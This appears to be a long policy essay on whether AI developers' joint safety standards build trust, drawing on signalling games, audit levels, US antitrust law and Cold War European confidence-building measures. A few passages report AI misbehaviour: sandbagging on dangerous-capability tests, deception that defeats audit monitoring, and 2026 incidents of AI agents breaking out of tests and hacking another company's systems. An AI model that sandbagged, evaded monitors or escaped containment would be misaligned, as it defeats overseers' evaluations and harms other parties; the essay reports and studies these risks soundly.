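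The experiment supported the theory's account of how signals build trust more than its predictions of how often they succeed. Benign players accounted for under 60% of first-round cooperation at the lowest stake and nearly 85% at the highest, and partners' trust rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Two benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the stakes had been moderate, because at high stakes many didn't dare to go first. But when players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the theory predicts full success for part of that range. Good signals help, but they may not be enough among developers that already deeply distrust each other.

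### From pledges to inspections

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to what AI developers tell each other, their users and regulators. Rosenstock argues that statements of good intentions can't work as signals by themselves, because they carry information only if the companies making them reliably behave better. A useful test of any signal is how easily a company could send it without doing what it is supposed to show.

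By that measure, published test results are better evidence than a pledge because they contain specific claims that could prove false. However, the developer still chooses what to test and what to leave out. An outside audit removes some of that choice, and an inspection on demand, of the kind European states accepted at Stockholm in 1986, also removes the choice of date. An unsafe developer could pass a scheduled audit by putting safeguards in place for a month, but to be confident of passing inspections at any time, it would have to keep them in place all year, as the standard requires.

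The percentages below are invented to show how much difference this could make. In every row, a developer starts out 50% confident that its rival is safe, and the pledge is the one from the opening section.

| Evidence | Safe developers that provide or pass it | Unsafe developers that do | Belief after success | Belief after refusal or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
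| Published test results | 85% | 60% | 59% | 27% |
| Scheduled outside audit | 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |
| Inspection on demand | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

With 100 developers of each kind, 90 of the 110 that pass an inspection on demand are safe. That is about 82%, above the 2/3 needed in the original assurance game. The 90 that fail include 10 safe developers that failed by chance, which is a reason to allow a second inspection before drawing conclusions.

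CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, classifies AI signals by when the sender incurs their cost. Public commitments to test models tie the developer's hands, money spent on test facilities is a sunk cost, and sustained verification is paid for in instalments. This classification is useful, but by Kydd's reasoning the timing and size of the cost matter less than which developers would be unwilling to bear it. An unsafe developer might willingly build an expensive test laboratory, because it can use the same equipment to improve its products. An audit costs safe and unsafe developers the same fee, but it is riskier for an unsafe developer because the auditor may find a problem.

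That chance depends on how hard the auditor looks. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
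| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 audits achievable and expected level 2 to become achievable that year, given some investment. They thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. This is a problem for the view that published standards create trust, because they say that in very high-stakes situations even a level 3 audit wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who thinks the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive. A developer that badly distrusts its rival is that kind of sceptic. The available audits can therefore reassure developers that are already on fairly good terms, but the audits that might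 convince hostile ones don't exist yet.

Even a thorough inspection becomes less informative with time. Patell and Guest note that formal models of signalling usually assume that a player's character is fixed, while real decision-makers leave or change their minds. Suppose that each year 10% of safe developers become unsafe, perhaps after a change of chief executive, and no unsafe developers become safe. An 82% belief that a developer is safe falls to 74% after one year and 66% after two, just short of 2/3. Inspections therefore have to continue, because staff changes can make the evidence that a company intends to keep the standard out of date even when the standard itself is unchanged.

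### Penalties and compliance without trust

Inspections have a second use, because whoever catches a breach may be able to punish it. In the harder version of the game from the opening section, a developer that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them gets 5, and no amount of trust makes keeping them worthwhile. Now add a penalty of 3 for any developer caught dropping its safeguards. It might be a fine, lost contracts or the loss of an accreditation that customers insist on. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its safeguards and *q* the probability that inspectors catch a breach. Then:

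- keeping safeguards is worth 4*p*, as before;
- dropping them is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 3*q* = 2 + 3*p* − 3*q*.

Keeping the safeguards is at least as good as dropping them when *p* ≥ 2 − 3*q*. If inspectors catch 40% of breaches, the developer should keep its safeguards once it is at least 80% sure that its rival will. If they catch 80%, the threshold is −0.4. Since *p* is never negative, the developer then does better by keeping its safeguards whatever its rival does.

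When inspectors catch 40% of breaches, the penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so trust becomes useful where it was useless before. Passing the inspection described above would provide just enough trust, 82% where 80% is needed. Once inspectors catch more than two-thirds of breaches, trust is no longer necessary. Each developer can then be confident that the other will keep its safeguards, but this is confidence in the inspectors and the penalty, since the rival may be as willing to cut corners as before.

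The definition of trust at the start assumed that a rival could gain by dropping its safeguards, and a large enough penalty removes that gain. Kydd also distinguishes trust from compliance under penalty. He defines trust as a belief about what the other side prefers, and a penalty changes what the other side does without changing how much it would like to exploit you. Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, would reject even Kydd's definition. On that view, people who would exploit others whenever they could gain from it can't really trust one another, because trust requires a willingness to give up some advantage.

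Effective enforcement can prevent trust from developing. Suppose that when violations have an 80% chance of being detected, 99% of safe developers and 97% of unsafe ones comply with the standard. A developer that sees its rival comply for a year should then raise its belief that the rival is safe from 50% to about 51%. If weaker enforcement led half the unsafe developers to break the standard, a year of compliance would raise that belief to 66%. So after ten years under a strict regime that worked well, companies could still know almost nothing about how their rivals would behave without it.

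If the aim is for developers to keep their safeguards, it mostly doesn't matter whether they trust each other. A patient needn't care whether two drug companies trust each other, provided that both test their drugs. Enforcement also protects a developer that trusts the wrong rival, and it can restrain companies that dislike each other. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) takes roughly this position on a standards body that AI executives proposed to G7 leaders in June 2026. It argues that the outcome would be only a suggestion if compliance were voluntary. It cites the G7's rules against money laundering, which financial markets back by shutting out countries that ignore them, and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce.

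But relying on enforcement alone leaves developers exposed in at least two ways. One is that a penalty that is large enough today may be too small later, when the safeguards matter most. Patell and Guest make this point about states, arguing that the advantage from powerful AI could far exceed the reputational damage of a broken promise, so an aggressive government might feign restraint and wait. The same reasoning applies to companies. If the payoff for a company that drops safeguards alone rises from 5 to 7, an expected penalty of 2.4 leaves it with 4.6, which is more than the 4 it would get by keeping them.

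Standards also cover only what their drafters thought of. Inspectors cannot penalise a company for failing to warn its rivals about a danger that nobody has named yet, or for exploiting a rival's voluntary pause. Developers need trust for those situations, and some of it might come from how they behave while they negotiate the enforcement rules. A company that argues for surprise inspections when it could have blocked them gives up something an unsafe company would want to keep. Once a regulator imposes the inspections on everyone, accepting them no longer reveals anything about a company.

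### Why AI safety standards are hard to write and check

The calculations so far assume that an inspector can tell whether a developer is keeping its safeguards. This is harder for AI safety than for a speed limit or a bank's capital, partly because nobody has settled how safe a model should be. At a panel in February 2026, reported in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Rebecca Weiss of the benchmarking organisation ML Commons repeatedly raised the problem of deciding what is "good enough". Étienne Chaponnière of the chipmaker Qualcomm contrasted AI with telecoms, where a phone that doesn't meet the standard can't ship. AI safety standards usually arrive after the products. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said some regulation already refers to standards that don't exist yet.

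A precise test soon becomes outdated. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* holds that specific, technically feasible requirements are crucial for judging compliance objectively. It also notes that bodies such as ISO typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. Brundage and colleagues count a system as "frontier" only if it is no more than a year behind the best. On the usual schedule, the models a test was designed for would therefore have left the frontier long before the test was first revised.

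Publishing a test can also spoil it. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can train a model to do well on them, or to refuse them while helping with similar ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use private tests and to protect their criteria from gaming. A workable standard might therefore publish the method, the number of attempts and the pass mark but keep the tasks secret. Outsiders would then have to take the auditor's word for how hard the tasks are, which loses some of the benefit of publication.

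The model an auditor tests may not be the one the public uses. A developer can change a model's risks without retraining it, for instance by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They also describe audits that examine a low-risk flagship product while the same company runs a riskier model internally. Their remedies include continuous monitoring and checks that the audited system matches the deployed one, which require much deeper access than an annual visit.

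Models may also behave differently when tested. Brundage and colleagues expect "strategically low-performing behavior", often called sandbagging, to become more likely as systems grow more capable. A sandbagging model scores below its real ability on a test for dangerous skills, and the developer may not know. Arms inspectors don't have this problem, because a tank doesn't change when it is inspected. If sandbagging and similar gaps raised the share of unsafe developers that pass an inspection from 20% to 60%, a pass would raise confidence that a developer is safe from 50% to only 60%, which is too low even for the original assurance game. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look for sandbagging from level 2 upwards, using access to the model's internal workings. This would help, but developers would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets.

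Process standards, which require certain steps rather than a pass mark, avoid some of these difficulties. One might require a company to test every major release, have somebody outside the product team approve it, or report incidents within three days. In Digital Watch's summary of the panel, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, calls process standards relatively future-proof and says specific evaluations will need updating as models advance. An inspector can also check compliance with process standards from documents and interviews, without measuring what the model can do.

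Process standards are weaker evidence, though, because a developer can follow every step and still use a bad test. If 95% of safe developers and 80% of unsafe ones would comply with a process standard, compliance raises a 50% belief that a developer is safe to just 54%. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* nevertheless suggests process standards, such as incident response plans, for building mutual trust between the United States and China. That may be a sensible place to start, since rivals can agree on them without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But leaving that question open is probably also why compliance is such weak evidence of safety.

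One compromise is a stable process standard with attached tests, which a committee can replace every few months. The committee would need engineers who know what the newest models can do, and most of those engineers work for the developers. They would have to keep meeting to argue over test results and decide when a test had stopped working. A published standard for frontier AI would therefore depend on much of the joint work that the process view recommends.

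## The view that joint standard-setting creates little trust or misplaced trust

Sceptics doubt that a shared standard, or the meetings to revise it, add much trust between rival companies. The companies may keep sending engineers because they already trust each other, or because they want something other than trust from the arrangement. Some sceptics also think the trust would be undeserved, or that it would harm customers and smaller companies.

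### Which came first

Marie-France Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) that states cooperate when it serves their interests. They agree on confidence-building measures when relations have already improved, so trust produces the measures. AI developers could likewise write standards together because they already trust each other for other reasons.

An observer could easily mistake the effect of good relations between companies for an effect of setting standards together. Suppose that of 100 pairs of rival companies, 50 are on good terms and 50 are on bad terms. A standard is set jointly by 80% of the friendly pairs and 20% of the hostile ones. Both companies keep their safeguards in 90% of friendly pairs and 30% of hostile ones, whether or not they have a standard.

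| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Pairs in which both keep their safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrote a standard** | 40 | 10 | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| **Did not** | 10 | 40 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Someone who compared only the two rows would wrongly conclude that the standard raised cooperation by 36 percentage points. A comparison among friendly pairs alone would show no effect, because they cooperate 90% of the time with or without the standard.

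A shared threat can mislead an observer in the same way. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests at several developers, and OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also began discussing a common standards body, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Companies that fear more accidents, or the laws that might follow, have reason both to write standards and to keep their safeguards. If they do both, the standards may not be the reason they kept the safeguards.

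Reverse causation can't explain the laboratory results, though. In the Amsterdam experiment, He and colleagues decided which participants could talk, so prior trust didn't determine who talked. Joint work could also matter even if Desjardins is right. Better relations might lead two developers in an assurance game to start working together, and the work might then raise each one's confidence in the other from 60% to the 67% they need. Macintosh claimed little more than this when he said that the process amplifies an existing potential.

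The best evidence against Desjardins would come from rivals on bad terms who had to work together, perhaps because a regulator ordered them to. If they later predicted and relied on each other better than similar rivals who had received no such order, the improvement would be due to the joint work. It would also count against her if companies kept to a demanding standard after their relations worsened. For the same reason, the Soviet exercises near Poland in 1981 are a useful test of the European measures.

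### Reassuring a developer that ought to worry

Joint work could also lead a developer to trust a rival that doesn't deserve it. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its rival will keep its safeguards, but the true chance is 50%. In the original assurance game, the developer will keep its own safeguards and get an average payoff of 2, when it would have averaged 2.5 by dropping them.

Misplaced trust is less dangerous between developers than between armies. A state that wrongly trusts its neighbour may be unprepared for an invasion, whereas a developer that wrongly trusts its rival loses some business, and the public still has one careful developer instead of none. False confidence does more harm when it replaces another precaution. A developer that believes its rival's agents are contained might defend its own servers against them less well, and a government might cut back its testing because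 the industry has a standard.

Shared tests can create false confidence too. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says that joint evaluations help developers avoid blind spots unique to one company. But a shared test can also give every company the same blind spot. Suppose two developers have different tests, each with an independent 30% chance of missing a particular danger. If they run both tests and share the warnings, they miss the danger 9% of the time. If they replace both with one better test that misses it 15% of the time, they are worse off, and each may take the other's clean result as confirmation of its own. A standard could avoid this by setting a common test as a minimum and encouraging developers to also run their own.

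Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, uses credit-rating agencies as a warning in the company's September 2026 post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status because it needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. The commission never published criteria for other agencies to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. They later gave their top rating to securities built on risky mortgages, which helped cause a financial crisis. An auditor that depends on AI developers for its income would have a similar reason to be lenient. The example is less relevant to joint standards in general, since the main faults Gomez describes were who paid the agencies and how hard it was to compete with them.

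As in the working-group example, more evidence produces false confidence on average only if developers misjudge how strong it is. For instance, a developer that doesn't allow for sandbagging might be 82% confident in a rival that passes an inspection when it should be only 60% confident. This could easily happen with a new kind of audit with no track record, but developers that refuse to work together have to judge each other from press releases, which isn't obviously safer.

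Developers could test for false confidence by recording how likely they think each rival is to meet a commitment, then checking the results later. If the rivals they rate at 80% meet their commitments about 80% of the time, their trust is well placed. The objection would also be weaker if governments and developers kept checking as carefully after the standard was adopted as they did before.

### The cartel charge

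Gomez's broader complaint in the same post was that the dominant American developers were forming "a cartel by any other name". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for AI companies to slow down together and for the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would exempt the companies from some of the usual limits on cooperation between competitors. Gomez agreed that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he objected to a few large companies writing the rules for everyone else. He compared them to the European carmakers of 1985, which wanted control over who could sell and service their cars and lobbied for an exemption from competition law on the grounds that modern cars were complex and safety-critical.

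Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, took a similar view two days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

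Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, so he has commercial reasons to oppose their rules. But safety rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the most basic audit of a frontier developer would cost up to $600,000. An audit at that price would take 6% of annual revenue from a company that takes in $10 million, and 0.006% from one that takes in $10 billion.

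The charge is compatible with the process view. Members of a price-fixing cartel may trust one another a great deal, since each relies on the others not to undercut the agreed price. Gomez objects to what the members would do with that trust. If he is right, joint standard-setting could lead developers to trust each other more and outsiders to trust all of them less.

The developers reply, in part, that they want less than their critics claim. The Indian Express reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July essay prompted the talks on a standards body, proposed that the government oversee it and that its staff include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended coordination as a way to "make sure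 we have enough time to do this safely", in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That request is hard to reconcile with Amodei's narrow waiver, unless the companies were asking for different things.

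Hassabis's design is a reasonable answer to the cartel charge if the outsiders can block rules as well as comment on them. Applying a rule only to highly capable models would also help, because its costs would fall mostly on the companies that wrote it. If small developers then joined by choice and new companies kept reaching the frontier, the charge would look weak. It would look stronger if the founders exempted their own riskiest internal models while demanding expensive audits of everyone else's products.

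### What competition law lets rivals share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, limits what developers can do together, whatever their motives. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Other agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without this weighing, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a collective slowdown could be one of them. It suggests that companies instead invest in safety research together and set their development timelines independently.

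The legal risk assessments in the table below draw on Mondaq and Felstead, and the last column applies the reasoning about evidence from the earlier sections.

| What rivals share or agree | Antitrust risk | What it reveals about a rival's willingness to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods, model vulnerabilities, defences | Fairly low | Little, since an unsafe developer wants these too |
| Technical reports of incidents | Fairly low | More, if nobody outside could have found the incident |
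| Common technical standards | Varies; a standard can shut out smaller companies | Depends on how demanding the standard is and who checks it |
| Unreleased models' abilities, training budgets, release dates | High | A good deal about its plans |
| An agreed pause | Highest | Most, because waiting is expensive |

The legally safest exchanges mostly give companies the least evidence of whether a rival would hold back. Lawyers can fairly easily approve a year of meetings on test design, but they have good reason to stop a conversation about whether the other company would delay a launch. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's public models in 2025 because they feared regulators. If so, that limit is weak evidence of how much they trusted each other.

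He also thinks OpenAI's charter could create a legal problem. OpenAI can stop competing with a safer project without making an agreement. But it also promises to assist the project, and the other developer would presumably have to consent to that. Once the two had settled the details, a court might find that they had agreed to limit the supply of a product. Mondaq also distinguishes between a company that slows its own development and several that agree to slow theirs. A developer can therefore show restraint by waiting on its own and hoping that others follow.

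Even under the rule of reason, courts may not count a safety benefit. A competition expert who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites a 1978 Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court rejected that defence. The expert thinks the ruling arguably stops courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefit. Developers would do better to argue that a common test improves their products or makes them easier to compare, which are benefits to competition itself.

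Felstead's 2025 legal analysis surveyed reforms that would make cooperation less risky, and his 2026 article sets out the main ones:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees qualifying joint research a rule-of-reason hearing and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output. An amendment could admit pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they were transparent, time-limited and open to review.
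- Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats, and apply the same idea to dangerous AI models.
- The FTC and the Justice Department could restore and update the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, adding "safe harbours", or kinds of conduct they would not normally challenge. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal.
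- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says how it would view a particular plan.

Only the amendment on pauses clearly covers the agreements that would reveal the most about trust. The other proposals would mainly protect exchanges that are already fairly safe legally, though that protection could still matter if company lawyers are blocking these exchanges out of caution.

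Officials have been more open to guidance than to an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division in September 2026, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. It seems that the department had issued neither a waiver nor guidance by mid-November. On 17 November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, and many were still asking for guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies acted between then and December.

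Guidance would also leave developers open to private lawsuits, because it commits only the agencies that issue it, though judges may find it persuasive. On 18 September AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) says the complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and on other executives' public support for it. The allegations are unproven, but the case gives executives a reason not to praise each other's restraint in public, and without that praise outsiders lose one weak sign of trust.

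### Voluntary rules in place of law

A voluntary standards body could also leave everyone less safe by making legislation seem unnecessary. Legislators have little time or technical knowledge, so they may be glad to leave the work to industry. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was less qualified than developers to know the details, and urged developers to draw up standards with the government. Senator Bernie Sanders, however, wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", according to CNA. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Cohere's CEO, Gomez, told a Toronto conference that the solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

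A company can stop taking part in a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. For about two years, most leading developers had let government institutes test major models around the time of release. Then Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The earlier record of kept promises was a weaker guide to what would happen next than governments might have hoped. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls Anthropic's decision a first for a major model and says it added to pressure to put the institute on a statutory footing.

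Under the plan that Australia announced in November 2026, refusing an independent evaluation could bring a penalty. Piper Alderman lists six duties for frontier companies that want to operate there:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
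- maintain and publish safety frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules.

The Australian government hasn't published a draft law or a starting date, or said how it will decide which companies are covered. Even so, its promise of a law is some evidence against the displacement argument, because it came after the developers' talks on a standards body had been public for two months. A security incident on a government website probably influenced the government more than the talks did. The displacement argument may apply better to the United States, where several of the developers are based and where, as CNN reported in September, the White House relied on companies to submit models for review voluntarily.

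Voluntary standards can also make a law easier to write. Australia's last two duties depend on safety frameworks that developers must write and standards that somebody must keep up to date. Without a tested method to require, regulators may have to settle for a vague duty to be careful.

A binding law also doesn't guarantee that rivals will be candid with each other. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding protections that limit how the government can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The November plan doesn't mention these protections, though the government has separately agreed to explore something similar. Without them, a developer that admits a near-miss to a working group may worry that the regulator will find out and open a case. Developers would then disclose less voluntarily, and mandatory reports would replace only some of the information rivals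 lose.

One could test the displacement argument by comparing the fate of similar bills in places with and without a credible voluntary standard among developers. If legislators cite the standard as a reason to delay or weaken a bill, the sceptics have a good case. If they copy its tests into law and add penalties, the standard has helped bring about the binding rules Sanders wants.

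## What worked in the European confidence-building measures, 1975 to today

Over many years in Cold War Europe, rival governments worked out safety measures together, wrote them down and eventually checked compliance. The three views imply different patterns in that record. If negotiation creates trust, governments should have grown less afraid of each other as the talks went on, even while the written terms were weak. If checkable terms create trust, that fear should have eased little until the terms were precise and inspectors could verify compliance. If the sceptics are right, both the terms and the trust should have followed political changes that the talks didn't cause.

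### Helsinki, 1975

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together every European state except Albania, along with the United States and Canada. Its first agreement, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, included a short document on confidence-building measures (CBMs). A state planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops was to tell the others at least 21 days ahead. It could also invite foreign observers and announce smaller manoeuvres and "major" troop movements, a term the document did not define. The measures were voluntary and included no way to verify announcements.

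According to Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building*, neither superpower really welcomed these measures. The pressure for them came from neutral and non-aligned states, which had no seat at the separate Vienna talks where NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were discussing troop cuts. These states insisted that the CSCE offer more on security than declarations of principle, and they had some power to insist because the CSCE took decisions by consensus. Rittberger, Efinger and Mendler (1988), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures (CSBM)*, argue that this rule let smaller countries keep the subject on the agenda when the superpowers had little interest in it, though the superpowers still controlled what the conference could finally agree.

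The measures were based on the idea that secrecy makes neighbours suspicious, so if armies routinely announced their exercises, their neighbours would be less likely to mistake one for an attack. Much of this information was no secret, since intelligence services would have found out about a large exercise anyway. Darilek thinks passing it on by agreement may have mattered more than the details, which is close to the process view. Critics of the measures objected that a government could announce an exercise, invite observers and then use it as cover for a surprise attack.

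Hosts could follow the terms without revealing much. *The Stockholm Talks* (1983), an American policy paper with a strongly anti-Soviet slant, says that Soviet hosts gave Western observers defective binoculars, kept them in prepared stands and showed them only set-piece manoeuvres. Lundin, who was a junior Swedish diplomat working on disarmament for much of this period, gives a similar but less partisan account in *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (2019). He recalls that observers under the voluntary rules ate well and learned hardly anything, so people joked that CBM stood for "calorie building meals". Many commanders in both alliances were content for observers to learn so little.

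### The exercises near Poland

In 1980 and 1981, as a reform movement threatened Poland's pro-Soviet government, the Soviet Union held large military exercises near the Polish border. Darilek calls this an obvious attempt at intimidation and a misuse of the confidence-building measures. *The Stockholm Talks* adds that the Soviet Union held some of the exercises without the notice that the Helsinki Final Act called for.

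The Polish case counts against the idea that talking had changed how the Soviet government behaved. The Helsinki commitments were very modest, and the Soviet Union apparently failed to meet even those once it had a strong reason not to. Fuller notice would not have helped the Poles much either. Three weeks' notice that a huge army will be exercising next door reassures only people who already believe that it is an exercise, and anyone else will see it as a threat.

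The talks survived, however, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and NATO decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Either superpower could have ended the process at the CSCE's review meeting in Madrid (1980–1983), according to Rittberger and colleagues, but neither was willing to let it collapse. Although a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner shortly before the meeting closed, the participants still agreed to hold a new conference on military confidence-building in Stockholm. When that conference opened in January 1984, it was the only place where East and West were still discussing arms control.

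Darilek counts this resilience among the main lessons of the European experience. It offers some evidence for the process view, since the habit of meeting outlasted the good relations that had started it. But governments can also keep meeting for reasons that involve little trust. Lundin reports that the Soviet delegation was instructed to muddle through and keep the conference going, while *The Stockholm Talks* expressed the hope that skilful American diplomacy would show the Soviet Union to be the obstacle to agreement.

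### Stockholm, 1986, and the Vienna Documents

The Stockholm conference ended in September 1986 with a much stricter text. Its measures had a new name, "confidence- and security-building measures" (CSBMs), because states meant them to be militarily significant, binding and verifiable. From 1990, successive Vienna Documents tightened them further.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, by 1992 |
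|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice of exercises** | 21 days | 42 days, plus a yearly calendar | As in 1986 |
| **Size that requires notice** | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Observers** | If the host chooses | Compulsory above 17,000 troops | Compulsory above 13,000 troops |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year on any state's territory, with no right of refusal | As in 1986, plus visits to check the data states exchange |
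| **Limits on exercises** | None | A year's notice above 40,000 troops; two years' above 75,000 | Only one exercise above 40,000 troops in two years |

The figures are mostly Darilek's. Rittberger and colleagues put the threshold for two years' notice at 70,000 troops.

Compulsory inspection made it harder for a government to prepare a surprise attack. The government could follow the rules, which would slow its preparations and might expose them, or break the rules and lose the advantage of surprise. Refusing an inspection under Stockholm warned other states of a possible attack, whereas a state that didn't invite observers under Helsinki, where invitations were voluntary, might simply have been secretive.

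Refusing a compulsory inspection could be much stronger evidence of aggressive plans than not inviting observers when inviting them is optional. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its neighbour's plans are peaceful. If 60% of peaceful states and 80% of aggressive ones decline to invite observers when free to choose, the government should lower its estimate only to 43% when its neighbour declines. If just 2% of peaceful states and 40% of aggressive ones refuse compulsory inspections, it should lower its estimate to 5% after a refusal.

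The text still had gaps, since three inspections a year were few for a country the size of the Soviet Union. Some analysts thought an attacker could undergo all three without revealing its plans. Others thought the risk of chance detection would deter any government from trying. A state could also accept extra inspections in a crisis, which would itself have been reassuring.

A more serious gap was the exemption for "alerts", exercises that begin without warning to the troops involved. A state had to announce an alert only when it started, so it could still use one to frighten a neighbour, much as the Soviet Union had tried to do with Poland. NATO countries wanted this freedom too. Early in the Stockholm talks, Lundin toured the participating states with a proposal to allow larger exercises in return for earlier notice. Western governments rejected it because they thought they needed large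 alert exercises. The United States also refused to give notice of naval movements. The Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992 kept the exemption for alerts.

### The talks, the text or Gorbachev

Governments agreed only to loose terms in 1975 but accepted inspections in 1986, most likely because of the talks themselves and the change in Soviet politics after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The stricter terms can't have caused their own adoption, so evidence of their effects has to come from what governments did and believed after 1986.

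Lundin's account provides the best evidence on the talks. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland did the most to bring the two alliances into contact, and helped to arrange meetings between the American and Soviet delegations. While delegates attacked each other in public, they tried to build trust in small private meetings. In 1985, after more than a year of this, the conference agreed to concentrate on militarily significant measures that could be checked. It set aside Soviet proposals for declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The negotiators also found that they had to define each term according to what an inspector could verify, whereas Helsinki had no agreed definitions.

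But the talks didn't persuade the people who controlled the Soviet army. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation, later described trying to convince Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, that giving notice of exercises and exchanging information would benefit the Soviet Union. In the passage Lundin quotes, Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres. Five arrows ran into West Germany, and shading marked the areas where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov said the army trained "for offensive, but not defensive operations", so it couldn't let anyone see what it was doing.

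This is one man's recollection, but it agrees with *Confidence-building Measures and International Security*, in which Scherbak (1991), a Soviet disarmament diplomat, concedes that Soviet doctrine was defensive in its political statements but offensive in its military planning. Scherbak writes that this mismatch gave others reason for suspicion. Western fears were therefore based on more than misunderstanding, and better communication with Ogarkov would have made NATO trust the Soviet Union less.

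The timing strongly suggests that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections because its leadership changed. Negotiators had argued for inspections for years, but in 1984 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko was still rejecting them. In 1986, according to Lundin, the new leadership gave the military "harsh instructions" to accept them. Scherbak reports that Western experts thought the Soviet side had conceded more than NATO at Stockholm, including on inspections and on the risk of a sudden attack.

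American politics changed as well. The Reagan administration at first saw the Stockholm talks as "arms control junk food", according to a description that Rittberger and colleagues repeat. But 1984 was an election year, and the administration had to answer voters worried about the arms race. It also wanted to help the allied governments that had accepted new American missiles despite mass protests. A modest agreement served both purposes. The next CSCE review meeting, due in November 1986, gave everyone a deadline.

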